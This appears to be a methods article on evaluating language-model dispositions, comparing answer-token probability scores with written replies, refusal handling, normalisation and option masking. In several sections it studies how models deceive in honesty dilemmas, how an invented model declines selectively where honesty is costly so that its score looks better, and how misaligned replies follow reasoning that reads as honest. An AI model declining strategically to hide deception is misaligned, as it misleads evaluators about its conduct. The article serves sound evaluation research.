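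A listed option such as "C) I would rather not advise" avoids that confusion. As Rupprecht and colleagues note, it lets a model decline while still returning a valid label. In an answer-token evaluation, it also lets the same forward pass give the probability of declining alongside those of A and B.

All nine models favoured whichever option came last, and Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than 20 times as often after it moved to the end. "Don't know" usually comes last, so the evaluator should rotate its position along with the others. Offering "don't know" can also change how often a model declines, as it did with Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents. The measured rate of declining therefore applies only to that prompt and does not show how often the model would decline in a free response.

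### When refusals fall unevenly

Deleting refusals is most harmful when an evaluation compares groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, focusing on tests for social bias, which often remove refusals before scoring because they have so little content to score. They collected 720 responses from three small open-weight models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Half the prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and half asked what to do, for instance about housing assistance.

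Two of the models never refused. On the prompts about feelings, Llama 3.1 8B refused in 43 of its 60 responses about North Koreans and in 20 of 60 about Americans. On the prompts about actions, it refused in 58 responses about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. The instruments were two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models that judged each response for bias. The toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals, and two of the judges flagged most responses, refusals and answers alike. The table shows the results for the other four instruments. Each figure is the score for North Koreans divided by the score for Americans, so a figure above 1 means that responses about North Koreans scored higher for bias.

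| Instrument | Feelings, refusals removed | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals removed | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | – | – |

Mistral flagged none of the responses to the prompts about actions, so it has no ratio there. The increase for HurtLex is an artifact of how the software splits words. It splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the HurtLex list, so every refusal matched. With "can" removed from the list, the ratios with refusals included are 0.77 and 0.97.

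A short calculation shows why the other ratios fell. Let $r$ be the fraction of responses that refuse and $b$ the average score of the rest, with subscripts for North Koreans and Americans. Deleting the refusals gives $b_N / b_A$, which does not contain the refusal rates at all. Keeping them with a score of zero gives

$$\frac{(1 - r_N)\, b_N}{(1 - r_A)\, b_A}$$

The refusal rates now count, but in the wrong direction, because a model appears less biased against North Koreans the more often it refuses to discuss them. On the prompts about actions, the three models together answered 122 of 180 times about North Koreans and 147 of 180 times about Americans. The ratio of these two counts is 0.83, and multiplying it by Bias-Lexicon's 0.98 gives the observed 0.81.

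Scoring refusals at the neutral midpoint of the scale does not help. If the non-refusals are equally biased for both groups, this still creates a difference between the groups, and its direction depends only on whether the non-refusals score above or below the midpoint.

A better judge would not solve the problem either. No single response shows that a model refuses one group twice as often as another, so an instrument that scores one response at a time cannot detect it. In 10 of the 154 refusals, the Llama judge named the refusal itself as the harm, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing two results that can change independently: the refusal rate for each group and the bias among the responses that answer.

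The refusal rate needs a careful definition. Twenty of the refusals about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curved apostrophe, which the original filter did not recognise. Without a correction, the ratio of refusal rates on the prompts about actions would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Replies that give a disclaimer and then answer are also hard to classify. The prompts about feelings produced 28 such replies about Americans and 8 about North Koreans. Counting them as refusals would almost eliminate the disparity, giving 48 of 180 for Americans and 51 of 180 for North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for such replies.

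Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) also use three categories in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They measured how often models refuse to write demeaning text about 41 demographic groups, and found higher refusal rates for Mexicans than for Americans, Canadians or the French. No fixed score for a refusal could be right, because a refusal protects the group in this test but withholds help when the request is for housing advice.

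Kashif and colleagues found refusals in only one model and note that prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals related to sanctions. Their study shows that the usual procedure can hide a large disparity, but not how common such disparities are.

### A model that declines when honesty is costly

The same problem arises in an honesty test when a model declines mostly on the items where it would otherwise deceive. In an invented test of 100 items, honesty costs nothing on 60 and has a price on the other 40. Two models give one reply to each item:

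| Model | Items | Honest | Deceptive | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60 without a cost | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| M | 40 with a cost | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| N | 60 without a cost | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| N | 40 with a cost | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Suppose also that if M had to choose on the 30 items it declines, it would be honest on 6 and deceptive on 24. Its answers would then match N's exactly, with 64 honest and 36 deceptive.

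The evaluator can score M's refusals in several ways. Denman, Baldwin and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing “I Don’t Know” Responses and Missing Survey Data*, list three that health researchers use for "don't know" responses: excluding them, recoding them to the neutral point of the scale, and recoding them to the mean. If *d* is the fraction of replies that decline and *s* is the honest share of the others, recoding to the mean gives an average score of $(1-d)s + ds = s$, the same as exclusion. Recoding to the neutral point gives $(1-d)s + d/2$. The evaluator could also count every refusal as a failure to be honest, or as a success in avoiding deception.

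| Treatment of refusals | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, or recoded to the mean | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Recoded to the neutral point | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Counted as not honest | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counted as not deceptive | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Replaced by what M would choose if it had to | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The same two models can change places or tie in the ranking, depending on how refusals are counted. Excluding refusals makes M look less deceptive than it is, because the missing answers are mostly deceptive and so are missing not at random.

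An answer-token score automatically excludes refusals within each item. Suppose that on every costly item M gives the honest letter a probability of 0.10, the deceptive letter 0.15 and refusing 0.75, and that on all remaining items it gives the honest letter 0.90 and the deceptive letter 0.10. Its renormalised honest share is 0.40 on the costly items and 0.90 on the rest. Every item has equal weight, so the average is 0.70. This is less inflated than 0.83, but M still appears more honest than N.

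Reporting refusals separately shows that M declines 30% of the items overall, 75% of those where honesty has a downside, and none of the others. This breakdown follows Kashif and colleagues' advice, but groups items by whether honesty has a downside instead of by nationality. It does not prove that M would have deceived, because the items with a downside may also be more ambiguous or sound more like requests for legal advice. But it shows that the score of 0.83 comes mostly from items where honesty has no downside.

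### Which treatment fits which target

When the goal is to predict what users will read, a refusal is an answer. The evaluator can report M's replies as 58% honest, 12% deceptive and 30% declining, without assuming anything about hidden preferences. The comparison with N also no longer seems contradictory, because M gives honest advice slightly less often than N (58% against 64%) and deceptive advice much less often (12% against 36%). Which model is preferable depends on whether refusals do any harm in the intended use.

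Excluding refusals is right when calculating the decided share. If the evaluator compares that share with an opinion poll, the refusal rates are also worth comparing, as Santurkar and colleagues did for the "Refused" option. A model and a population can agree in the answers they give but differ greatly in how often they answer.

A refusal is a missing answer only for the forced share. Excluding refusals then means guessing that the declined items would have turned out like the answered ones, which for M gives 0.83 when the true value is 0.64. Counting every refusal as deceptive or every refusal as honest gives the worst-case bounds, 0.58 and 0.88.

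The neutral score estimates none of these three quantities unless the hidden answers happen to split evenly. An even split is a defensible assumption for people who know nothing about a subject and would guess, though Elkjær and Wlezien found signs of such guessing on only some of their questions. It is a poor assumption for a model that declines because of the consequences of answering honestly.

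## Do answer-token scores match what the model writes?

In the invented shopkeeper item, the honest share is 0.80 by letter probabilities and 0.57 among written replies that choose an option. Since 2024, several research groups have compared the two measurements on real models and found that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model writes. How far this distorts a score depends on the cause, which cannot be determined from the disagreement rate alone.

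### The first comparisons

Wang and colleagues put 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA to six chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral). They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. Each time, they recorded which option's letter had the highest probability as the first token, counting "Refused" as an option. They then had the model write a reply, always taking the most probable next token, and classified which option the reply gave. They counted a mismatch whenever the two answers differed, including when the model refused in writing but another option's letter had the highest probability.

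For Llama 2, the mismatch rate between answer-token scores and what the model wrote fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but not all of it. The smallest model refused at most 51.4% of the questions, so at least 14.8 percentage points of its mismatch rate must have another cause.

Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced mismatches in five of the six. Showing them an example of the answer format worked less well than that instruction, also in five of the six. The example ended with "Answer: C", and C then became Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction. Its written answers stayed more evenly spread, so the example distorted the letter probabilities much more than the written answers.

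Mismatches in opposite directions cancel, so the error in a score can be smaller than the mismatch rate. On a set of two-option honesty items, let *b* be the fraction where the letter is honest and the reply deceptive, and *c* the fraction where the letter is deceptive and the reply honest. The mismatch rate is *b* + *c*, but the error, meaning the honesty rate measured from letters minus the rate measured from replies, is *b* − *c*. If the mismatch rate is 40%, the error can be anywhere from −40 to +40 percentage points.

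Tests with an answer key show how much these mismatches cancel out in practice. The table gives results on MMLU. The row for Google's Gemma comes from a follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of the letters | Accuracy of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
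| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B have similar rates of mismatch between answer-token scores and written answers, but the scores understate accuracy by 21 percentage points for one model and 6 for the other. On a disposition test, nobody knows in advance in which direction the scores will be wrong.

The follow-up tested whether a model's letters or its written answers change less when the question changes in ways that should not matter, such as typing errors or a new order of options. It measured the spread of answers by their entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if each of four options is chosen equally often. When the order of options changed, the entropy was 1.04 bits for Llama 2 7B's letters and 0.68 for its written answers. For Gemma, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral, whose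 letters and written answers usually agreed, both were 0.52.

Some of the written answers' stability comes from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, which counts as perfect consistency. The letters were also at a disadvantage because they were read at the first token, where Llama 2 always wrote a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". When Wang and colleagues read the letters one token later for Llama 2 and two tokens later for Gemma, the letters became slightly more stable, but remained less stable than the written answers.

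### Three causes of disagreement

A letter score can differ from the written answers because of the residual mass, when replies outside the option set favour a different option. A reply may also open with an option token and then choose something else, as some yes-or-no replies to negative questions did. The model may also reason before it answers and reach a different answer from the one it would have given immediately.

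The three effects add up exactly. Let *s* be A's renormalised share. Take the replies that begin with an option letter and choose an option, and let *s′* be the fraction that choose A when one reads them to the end. As before, *w* is the fraction of option-choosing replies that begin with some other token, and *q* is A's share of those. The decided share without reasoning is $D = (1-w)s' + wq$. If *F* is the decided share after reasoning, then

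$$s - F = (s - s') + w(s' - q) + (D - F)$$

The terms on the right are the effects of contradicted letters, residual mass and reasoning.

Suppose a quarter of the replies beginning with "A" in the shopkeeper item end up recommending silence. The replies that begin with a letter then choose A with probability 0.09 and B with 0.06, so *s′* is 0.60 and the contradicted letters account for 0.20. The residual mass adds 0.77 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.08, and the decided share is 0.52. If reasoning would raise that share to 0.70, the reasoning term is −0.18. The three terms sum to a difference of only 0.10 between the letters and the reasoned answers, although two of them are about twice that size.

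To separate the effects, an evaluator can sample whole replies without reasoning, sort them by first token, and then sample again with reasoning. The effects need to be separated because their remedies differ. The remedy for a contradicted letter is to read further into the reply, and the remedy for residual mass is an audit. An effect of reasoning is not an error if people will use the model with reasoning off. Llama 2's replies opened with a space instead of an option letter, so none of its mismatches can come from a first token that the later text contradicts.

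The equation assumes that both answers come from the same prompt. Many studies add an instruction to give only a letter, and the new wording can change the answer. For example, in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked six open-weight models to choose among four or six candidates with short profiles, name a candidate they had rejected, and say which fact its profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence to one profile, asked again, and recorded both the model's written choice and the probability of each letter when the model was told to answer with only a letter.

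In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model's written answer switched to that film, but the probability of the film's answer letter rose only from 0.055 to 0.079.

Over the whole experiment, the two measurements agreed on the direction of the effect when Rastogi compared a relevant sentence with an irrelevant one in the same profile. They disagreed in four of the six comparisons that placed the same sentence in the rejected candidate's profile and in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Rastogi tested three explanations, including a ceiling on how far a high probability can rise, and found no support for any of them. The same problem could affect disposition studies that compare conditions, such as honesty when it has a downside and when it doesn't. A constant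 error would cancel out in such a comparison, but the choice of measurement reversed the sign of the effect in these four.

The probabilities of the option letters were also not always available. One reasoning model opened every reply with its reasoning block, so reading its answer from the letter probabilities failed on all 425 prompts. For another model, the list of probable tokens included every option letter on 55.4% of prompts with four options and 32.8% of prompts with six.

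Classifying the model's written replies also produces errors. In 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, Rastogi's original rule for extracting the choice returned an option that the model had just rejected. With that rule, six comparisons would have been statistically significant instead of four. A disagreement between the answer letters and the text is evidence against the letters only if somebody has checked how the text was classified.

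### Does reasoning make models more honest?

Yuan and colleagues used the probabilities of answer letters to measure how reasoning affects honesty. In the condition without reasoning, they measured the probabilities of A and B directly after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, they first had the model deliberate, either for a set number of sentences between 1 and 64 or with no set length, and then added a prompt asking for a decision before measuring the probabilities. Without reasoning, the honest option's letter had the higher probability about 80% of the time. Reasoning made models significantly more likely to choose honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

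They do not report the option mass in either condition or say whether they renormalised the probabilities. Both omissions matter because the option mass could easily differ between the conditions. A chat model that has just read a dilemma may well begin with "This is a difficult situation", but after words such as "the better option here is", it is almost certain to write a letter.

Suppose the honest and deceptive letters have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03 before reasoning, and 0.784 and 0.196 after it. The honest letter's probability rises only because the option mass, the sum of the two, rises from 0.15 to 0.98. Its renormalised share stays at 0.80. If the published figures are raw probabilities, some of the reported increase could also come from a rise in option mass.

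Renormalising removes that problem but not the selection problem. The share before reasoning would still describe only the letters, while the decided share of all written replies in the shopkeeper item was 0.57. If reasoning raised that share to 0.80, comparing the renormalised letters would show no change. The comparison can also make a mostly honest model seem to become more honest when it hasn't. This happens if "A" is sometimes an article before reasoning but never after the decision prompt, because the first score is then too close to one half.

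The count of reversals is the most secure part of the result, because multiplying both probabilities by the same factor cannot change which letter leads. Yuan and colleagues recorded how often the leading letter changed from deceptive to honest and how often it changed back the other way. These counts are good evidence that the models' choice of letter moved toward honesty, but how much their written advice changed remains unknown.

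Reasoning may not be the only cause of the change either. For dilemmas where the answer changed, Yuan and colleagues measured the scores of the answer letters at the end of each sentence of the reasoning. Often the new answer was already ahead before the model had written anything, so in those cases the request to deliberate was enough to change the answer. A control with the same request and decision prompt but no reasoning in between would measure the effect of the request alone.

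Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the decision could be predicted from the reasoning text. Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 3 27B's reasoning with the decision cut off, and predicted the outcome correctly for about 97% of honest recommendations and 53% of deceptive ones. The text did carry information about the decision, since the predictor guessed "deceptive" for 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% figure as no better than chance. Still, nearly half of the deceptive decisions followed reasoning that looked as if it would end in honesty. In those cases, a letter read after the reasoning shows a decision that a reader of the reasoning would miss.

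In a later experiment in the same study, Yuan and colleagues took pairs of reasoned replies that had chosen the same letter, blended the model's internal states from the two, and measured the letter's absolute probability as the blend shifted from one reply to the other. In Qwen3-4B it averaged 1.00, leaving almost no probability for other tokens. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it averaged 0.98 between honest replies and 0.66 between deceptive ones. They interpret such drops as a sign that deceptive answers are unstable and give way to honest ones. The drop supports this interpretation if the remaining 0.34 went to the honest letter, but not if it went to tokens outside the option set, which would mean the model had become less likely to answer with a letter.

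### Which measurement predicts people better?

Some comparisons judge the measurements by how well they predict human behaviour. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, studied models that predict what shoppers will do, such as whether they will redeem a coupon. They read the probability of "YES", renormalised over "YES" and "NO", either immediately or after the model had written a few sentences of explanation. For the open-weight models, both measurements are answer-token scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

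They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen customer who acted gets a higher score than one who did not. The immediate score did better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, by up to 14.5 percentage points. The combinations share models and customers, so they are weaker evidence than 13 independent tests. One combination used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, which gave no token probabilities, so the researchers compared a number the model wrote before an explanation with one it wrote after.

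Writing explanations seems to have made the models rely less on useful evidence. In a model trained to explain itself before answering, the correlation between its predictions and customers' past redemption rates fell from 0.72 to 0.31 when it wrote an explanation. In a related test, inserting an empty or neutral reasoning block didn't cause similar harm, so the content of the explanation was responsible.

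This supports using immediate probabilities for ranking, but a disposition score is usually a level. For one model, the immediate score ranked customers by their likelihood of redeeming a coupon slightly better than the score taken after an explanation (an AUC of 0.697 against 0.682). But the immediate probability of redemption averaged 0.76, when only 20% of customers redeemed a coupon. After an explanation, the average was 0.21. An honesty score with the same fault might rank the dilemmas correctly but still be wrong about how often the model is honest.

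*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a much larger scale, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The models received descriptions of real survey respondents and predicted their answers to questions about politics in the United States and Germany. Three of the methods read token probabilities. Others had the model write only a valid option, reason before answering, state a probability for every option, or reply freely and then classify its own reply.

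Having the model write a valid option predicted individual answers better than first-token probabilities did on all four surveys. The estimated gain in F1 score, an accuracy measure that here gives every option equal weight, was about 0.02 to 0.03 on the American surveys and 0.23 to 0.24 on the German ones. The token methods also produced more invalid answers, especially with reasoning models. On three of the four surveys, having the model state probabilities predicted the distribution of answers within a group better than having it write a single option. Reasoning did not consistently improve the predictions.

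Agreement with voters is the right way to judge methods for simulating voters, but it cannot show which method best describes how the model itself behaves. A model may correctly predict a conservative's vote without ever expressing a conservative opinion itself. Ahnert and colleagues make the same distinction and leave open whether their results apply to evaluations of the models themselves.

One of their tests is easier to reuse because it needs no human answers. They reversed the order of the options, or replaced the option text with letters, and measured how often a model's answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when they wrote a valid option and 0.76 when they replied freely. A score of 0.27 means that much of the result depends on the layout of the question,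 though a stable answer can still be wrong.

### The case for measuring probabilities directly

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that questioning a language model is no substitute for measuring its probabilities. For example, researchers can test whether a model has learned English agreement by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "the keys are" and "the keys is", or by asking it which is correct. Hu and Levy found that a model's answers to such questions are not a consistent guide to its abilities. They recommend measuring probabilities directly when a task translates easily into them.

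This supports answer-token scores less than it may seem to, because an evaluator who shows a model two options and reads the probabilities of their letters is still asking the model a question. Wang and colleagues point out that the method combines prompting with probability measurement. A direct version of the shopkeeper item would compare the probabilities of an honest and a deceptive sentence in the conversation itself.

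Directly measured probabilities can also disagree with what a model writes. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to test whether models use a person's stated pronouns. The probability test puts each of four pronouns into a sentence and takes the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. The generation test lets the model continue the text and takes the first pronoun it uses. They adapted three datasets so that both tests could use the same material, and ran both tests on six models. The tests conflicted on 20.2% of cases, and on 24.2% of those with the pronoun "xe".

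Part of this disagreement is sampling noise, because the most probable pronoun was compared with a single sampled continuation. A model that gives the right pronoun the highest probability and uses it in 80% of its continuations would have a 20% conflict rate by chance alone. More worrying, the correlation between the two tests on one dataset ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, where 1 would be perfect. The probability test was therefore almost useless for predicting which people a model would misgender. Human readers of 2,400 continuations also found behaviour that neither test measures, such as avoiding pronouns altogether.

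Research on emergent misalignment has adopted a similar measure. The term describes models that become harmful on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, pairs each test question $q_i$ with a fixed misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and a fixed aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length. The likelihood margin over *n* questions is

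$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ln P(a_i^+ \mid q_i) - \ln P(a_i^- \mid q_i)\big]$$

Nadaf prefers the margin to having another model judge written replies. The judge used only about ten different scores, so the number of replies below a threshold depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score. The margin varies smoothly and registers small changes. It is also differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would alter it. Nadaf used this property to study the first step of training, which would not have been possible with a count of harmful replies.

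Those are good reasons to use the margin for studying training, but Nadaf's own results show how poorly it can predict conduct. One model learned from harmful examples in four subjects, and another from the same amount of harmless material. The changes are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm:

| Training material | Change in log probability of the misaligned answers | Change in the margin | Misaligned written replies |
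|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +128.2 | +44.4 | 26.9% |
| Harmless | +115.2 | +38.0 | 1.0% |

After harmless training, the model hardly ever wrote a misaligned reply, yet the margin moved almost as far as it did after harmful training. The margin alone would therefore have been badly misleading, so Nadaf subtracts the harmless model's change, which leaves 13 nats on the misaligned answers.

Such a gap is possible because any particular long text is extremely improbable. If an answer has a log probability of −200 and gains 128 nats, its probability is still only about $5 \times 10^{-32}$. The two fixed answers therefore act as an option set with an option mass close to zero, so the worst-case bounds on how often the model chooses misaligned answers are almost 0 and almost 1, whatever the margin.

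Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, state that their version of the margin does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned replies. They divide each log probability by the number of tokens in the answer, and they measure written replies separately. For three fine-tuned models on the same nine questions, with 16 replies to each, the results were:

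| Harmful training subject | Mean margin per token | Misaligned written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Finance | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The models trained on medicine and sports had negative margins, meaning they assigned slightly higher probability per token to the aligned answers, yet about 40% of their written replies were misaligned. The sports model had the lowest margin but wrote misaligned replies slightly more often than the medical one. Nine questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but they do show that a model with a margin near zero can still write misaligned replies at a high rate.

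## Which normalisation should an evaluation use?

An evaluator can compute several scores from the same token probabilities, including the likelihood margin. In the shopkeeper item, the letter A has a raw probability of 0.12, a renormalised share of 0.80 and log-odds over B of 1.39. All three are correct, but they estimate different things, so an evaluator who reports one as if it were another will mislead readers.

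### Raw probability

The raw probability P(A) is the fraction of replies that would begin with the token "A" if the software sampled from the model's own distribution. It is a poor measure of preference because it rises and falls with the option mass.

Chat services often adjust the distribution before drawing from it. The temperature setting divides every logit by a constant *T*, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio of A to B in the shopkeeper item rises from 4:1 to 16:1, and A's share of their combined probability rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, and drops the rest. In the shopkeeper item, "I", "It", "My", "A", "Point" and "Keep" together reach 0.97, so the software would drop "B" and no reply could start with it.

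Ansari found that top-p sampling usually changes little. With a threshold of 0.95, it moved models' choices of a random number further from uniform by a median of 0.035, on a scale from 0 to almost 1. But in one test at a temperature of 0.7, it left a small model with only 5 of the 30 possible numbers, and with 11 on a second machine with slightly different rounding. A score computed at temperature 1 with no cut-off is a reasonable standard, but it may not match what users of a particular service see.

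### Renormalised share

Dividing each option's probability by the option mass keeps only the ratio between the options. The result is exact for software that permits only the two letters, but it matches the decided share only if replies that choose an option in other ways split between the options in the same proportion.

Two results from Cappelletti and colleagues show how much the quality of this ratio can vary when a model would rarely write a letter first. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid letter only 2.4% of the time, yet taking its most probable letter as the answer gave an accuracy of 97.1%. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, always began with "The", and its most probable letter was right only 31.8% of the time. Gemma did know the material, because its accuracy rose to 98.3% when the researchers supplied an answer stem. The renormalised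 shares alone could not have revealed this difference between the models. The researchers could detect it by scoring the answers against a key, but a disposition test has no answer key.

### Log-odds

The log-odds of two single-token options are the difference between their logits. They contain the same information as the renormalised share, but on an unbounded scale, which makes differences easier to see when shares are close to 0 or 1. For example, when the share rises from 0.98 to 0.998, the odds become about ten times as high and the log-odds rise from 3.9 to 6.2.

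Like the share, the log-odds do not depend on the option mass, so a large value can look decisive even when the model would almost never produce either option. Suppose an evaluation scores approving and disapproving words, and the approving words have a total probability of 0.00009 and the disapproving words 0.000001. The log-odds are 4.5, which corresponds to an approval share of 99%, but only about one reply in 11,000 would begin with any of the scored words.

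The choice of normalisation affects what can be concluded from Shi's eight-token score for moral judgments. Shi found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations that separates questions framed by a rule from questions framed by consequences, then pushed the activations along it and measured the change in log-odds. On rule-framed questions about acceptable actions, the mean change was 2.03, which multiplies the odds of approval by about 7.6. This is a substantial change in the model's replies if the eight tokens hold most of the probability, but readers would notice nothing if they hold a ten-thousandth of it. The push could also have moved probability from the eight tokens to other tokens, which the log-odds would not measure.

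A large change in log-odds may not alter any judgment, even when the option mass is high. On ten consequence-framed questions from a separate set, the mean change was 2.61, but the model's judgment stayed the same on all ten. Shi suggests the model was already confident on these questions. Pushing the activations in two random directions, at a lower strength, also shifted the log-odds by 0.64 and 0.78 on average, compared with 1.72 for the direction under study. A shift of about 0.7 doubles or halves the odds, so even a change that large can't be interpreted without a comparison with random directions.

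Averages of log-odds can also mislead, because a single extreme item can dominate them. If the honest option's shares on three items are 0.9999, 0.30 and 0.30, their mean is 0.53. Their log-odds average 2.5, which converts back to a share of 0.92, although the deceptive option leads on two of the three items. Log-odds are best suited to comparing the same items under two conditions, with the option mass recorded in both.

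### Adding up the spelling variants

When an option has several spellings, the evaluator should add their probabilities before dividing:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_A} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_A} P(v) + \sum_{v \in V_B} P(v)}$$

Here $V_A$ is the list of scored spellings of A, for example with and without a space in front, and $V_B$ is the corresponding list for B. Averaging separate shares for each spelling would be a mistake, because a spelling the model almost never uses would count as much as its usual one.

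*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) is a good example of the procedure. Lin gave eleven open-weight models 189 interviews and had them rate each participant on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. Lin began each reply with "Answer:", added the probabilities of each option with and without a leading space, and divided by the total over all options. Lin also kept this total, the option mass, as a measure of format compliance. Keeping it takes no extra computation and lets anyone recover the raw probabilities from the shares and calculate the worst-case bounds.

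For ordered answers, Lin turned the shares into an expected rating:

$$E = \sum_k k \, s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the renormalised share of rating *k*. If the ratings 0 to 3 have shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected rating is 2.0, whereas the most likely rating is 3. The expected rating uses the whole distribution, and it changes gradually as the shares change. But it inherits the weaknesses of the shares, and a rating of 1.5 can describe a model that is torn between 0 and 3 as well as one that is torn between 1 and 2.

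### Options longer than one token

An evaluation that reads only the first token cannot distinguish between options that share it. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked models for their stance on health claims, with seven answers from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree". For both models whose probabilities they read, the two extreme answers begin with the same token, "Strongly". For each of these answers, they therefore multiplied the probability of "Strongly" by the probability that the answer's second word, "Agree" or "Disagree", came next. They then renormalised over the seven answers.

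"Somewhat Agree" and "Somewhat Disagree" also share their first word, but Qi and Lerman describe the correction only for the "Strongly" pair. Without the correction, both "Somewhat" answers would get the same probability, and a model that was certain of one would appear evenly split between them. Their uncertainty scale runs from 0 (certainty) to 1 (an even spread over all seven answers), so an even split between two answers scores ln 2 / ln 7, or 0.356. They report that uncertainty rarely fell below about 0.35 and attribute this floor to probability left on the other stance tokens. An uncorrected "Somewhat" pair would produce almost the same floor, but that does not prove it was the cause.

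Single words can cause the same problem. If a vocabulary splits "Unacceptable" into "Un" and "acceptable", an evaluator who scores only "Un" also counts replies that begin with "Unfortunately".

The general remedy is to compute the probability of the whole option:

$$P(y) = \sum_{v} \Big[ \prod_i P(v_i \mid x, v_{<i}) \Big] \, P(\text{end} \mid x, v)$$

The sum runs over the scored spellings *v* of option *y*, the product runs over each spelling's tokens, and *x* is the prompt. The last factor is the probability that the answer ends there. It is needed when one option is the start of another. For example, some of Lin's prompts asked for a total between 0 and 24. In a vocabulary with one token per digit, "1" also begins every total from 10 to 19. If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and the number ends there 5% of the time, a total of 1 has a probability of 0.03.

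An evaluation must define where an answer ends. Lin treats a number as complete if the next token is not a digit, while Ansari requires the reply to stop or start a new line. A reply such as "17, because I like primes" therefore counts as 17 under Lin's rule and as no valid answer under Ansari's. The two rules can give very different results. When Ansari began Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies with "Answer: ", the model almost never stopped straight after a number, so its option mass was below 0.0001, even though it may have chosen a number every time. Counting a line break as the end also accepts replies that have not ended, because a chat model may continue on the next line. For a disposition test, Lin's kind of rule is better, since it excludes only the continuations that change which option the text names.

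The option mass computed this way is a prediction that an evaluator can check against sampled replies. For one small model, Ansari calculated that 15.0% of replies would contain only a valid number, and 14.4% of 5,000 sampled replies did.

### Masking and conditioning

When every option is a single token, blocking all other tokens gives the same result as renormalising the option probabilities, but with longer options the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose an evaluation permits only "Strongly agree" and "No". The model begins with "Strongly" with probability 0.5, but then writes "agree" with probability only 0.01, because it usually continues with "disagree". It begins with "No" with probability 0.3. Assume that it always stops after completing either answer.

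Software that restricts a model's output usually masks tokens one position at a time. At the first position it permits "Strongly" and "No", and after "Strongly" it permits only "agree". The probability of "Strongly agree" is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.3} \times 1 = 0.625$$

Conditioning on the whole option instead asks how often the model would write "Strongly agree" among the replies that match either option in full:

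$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3} = 0.016$$

Masking makes "Strongly agree" the favourite, although the model would freely write it in 0.5% of replies and "No" in 30%. The software commits to "Strongly" before it reaches the point where the model would have disagreed, and by then only "agree" is available. In general, if $m_i$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *i* along the path to option *y*, then

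$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_i m_i}$$

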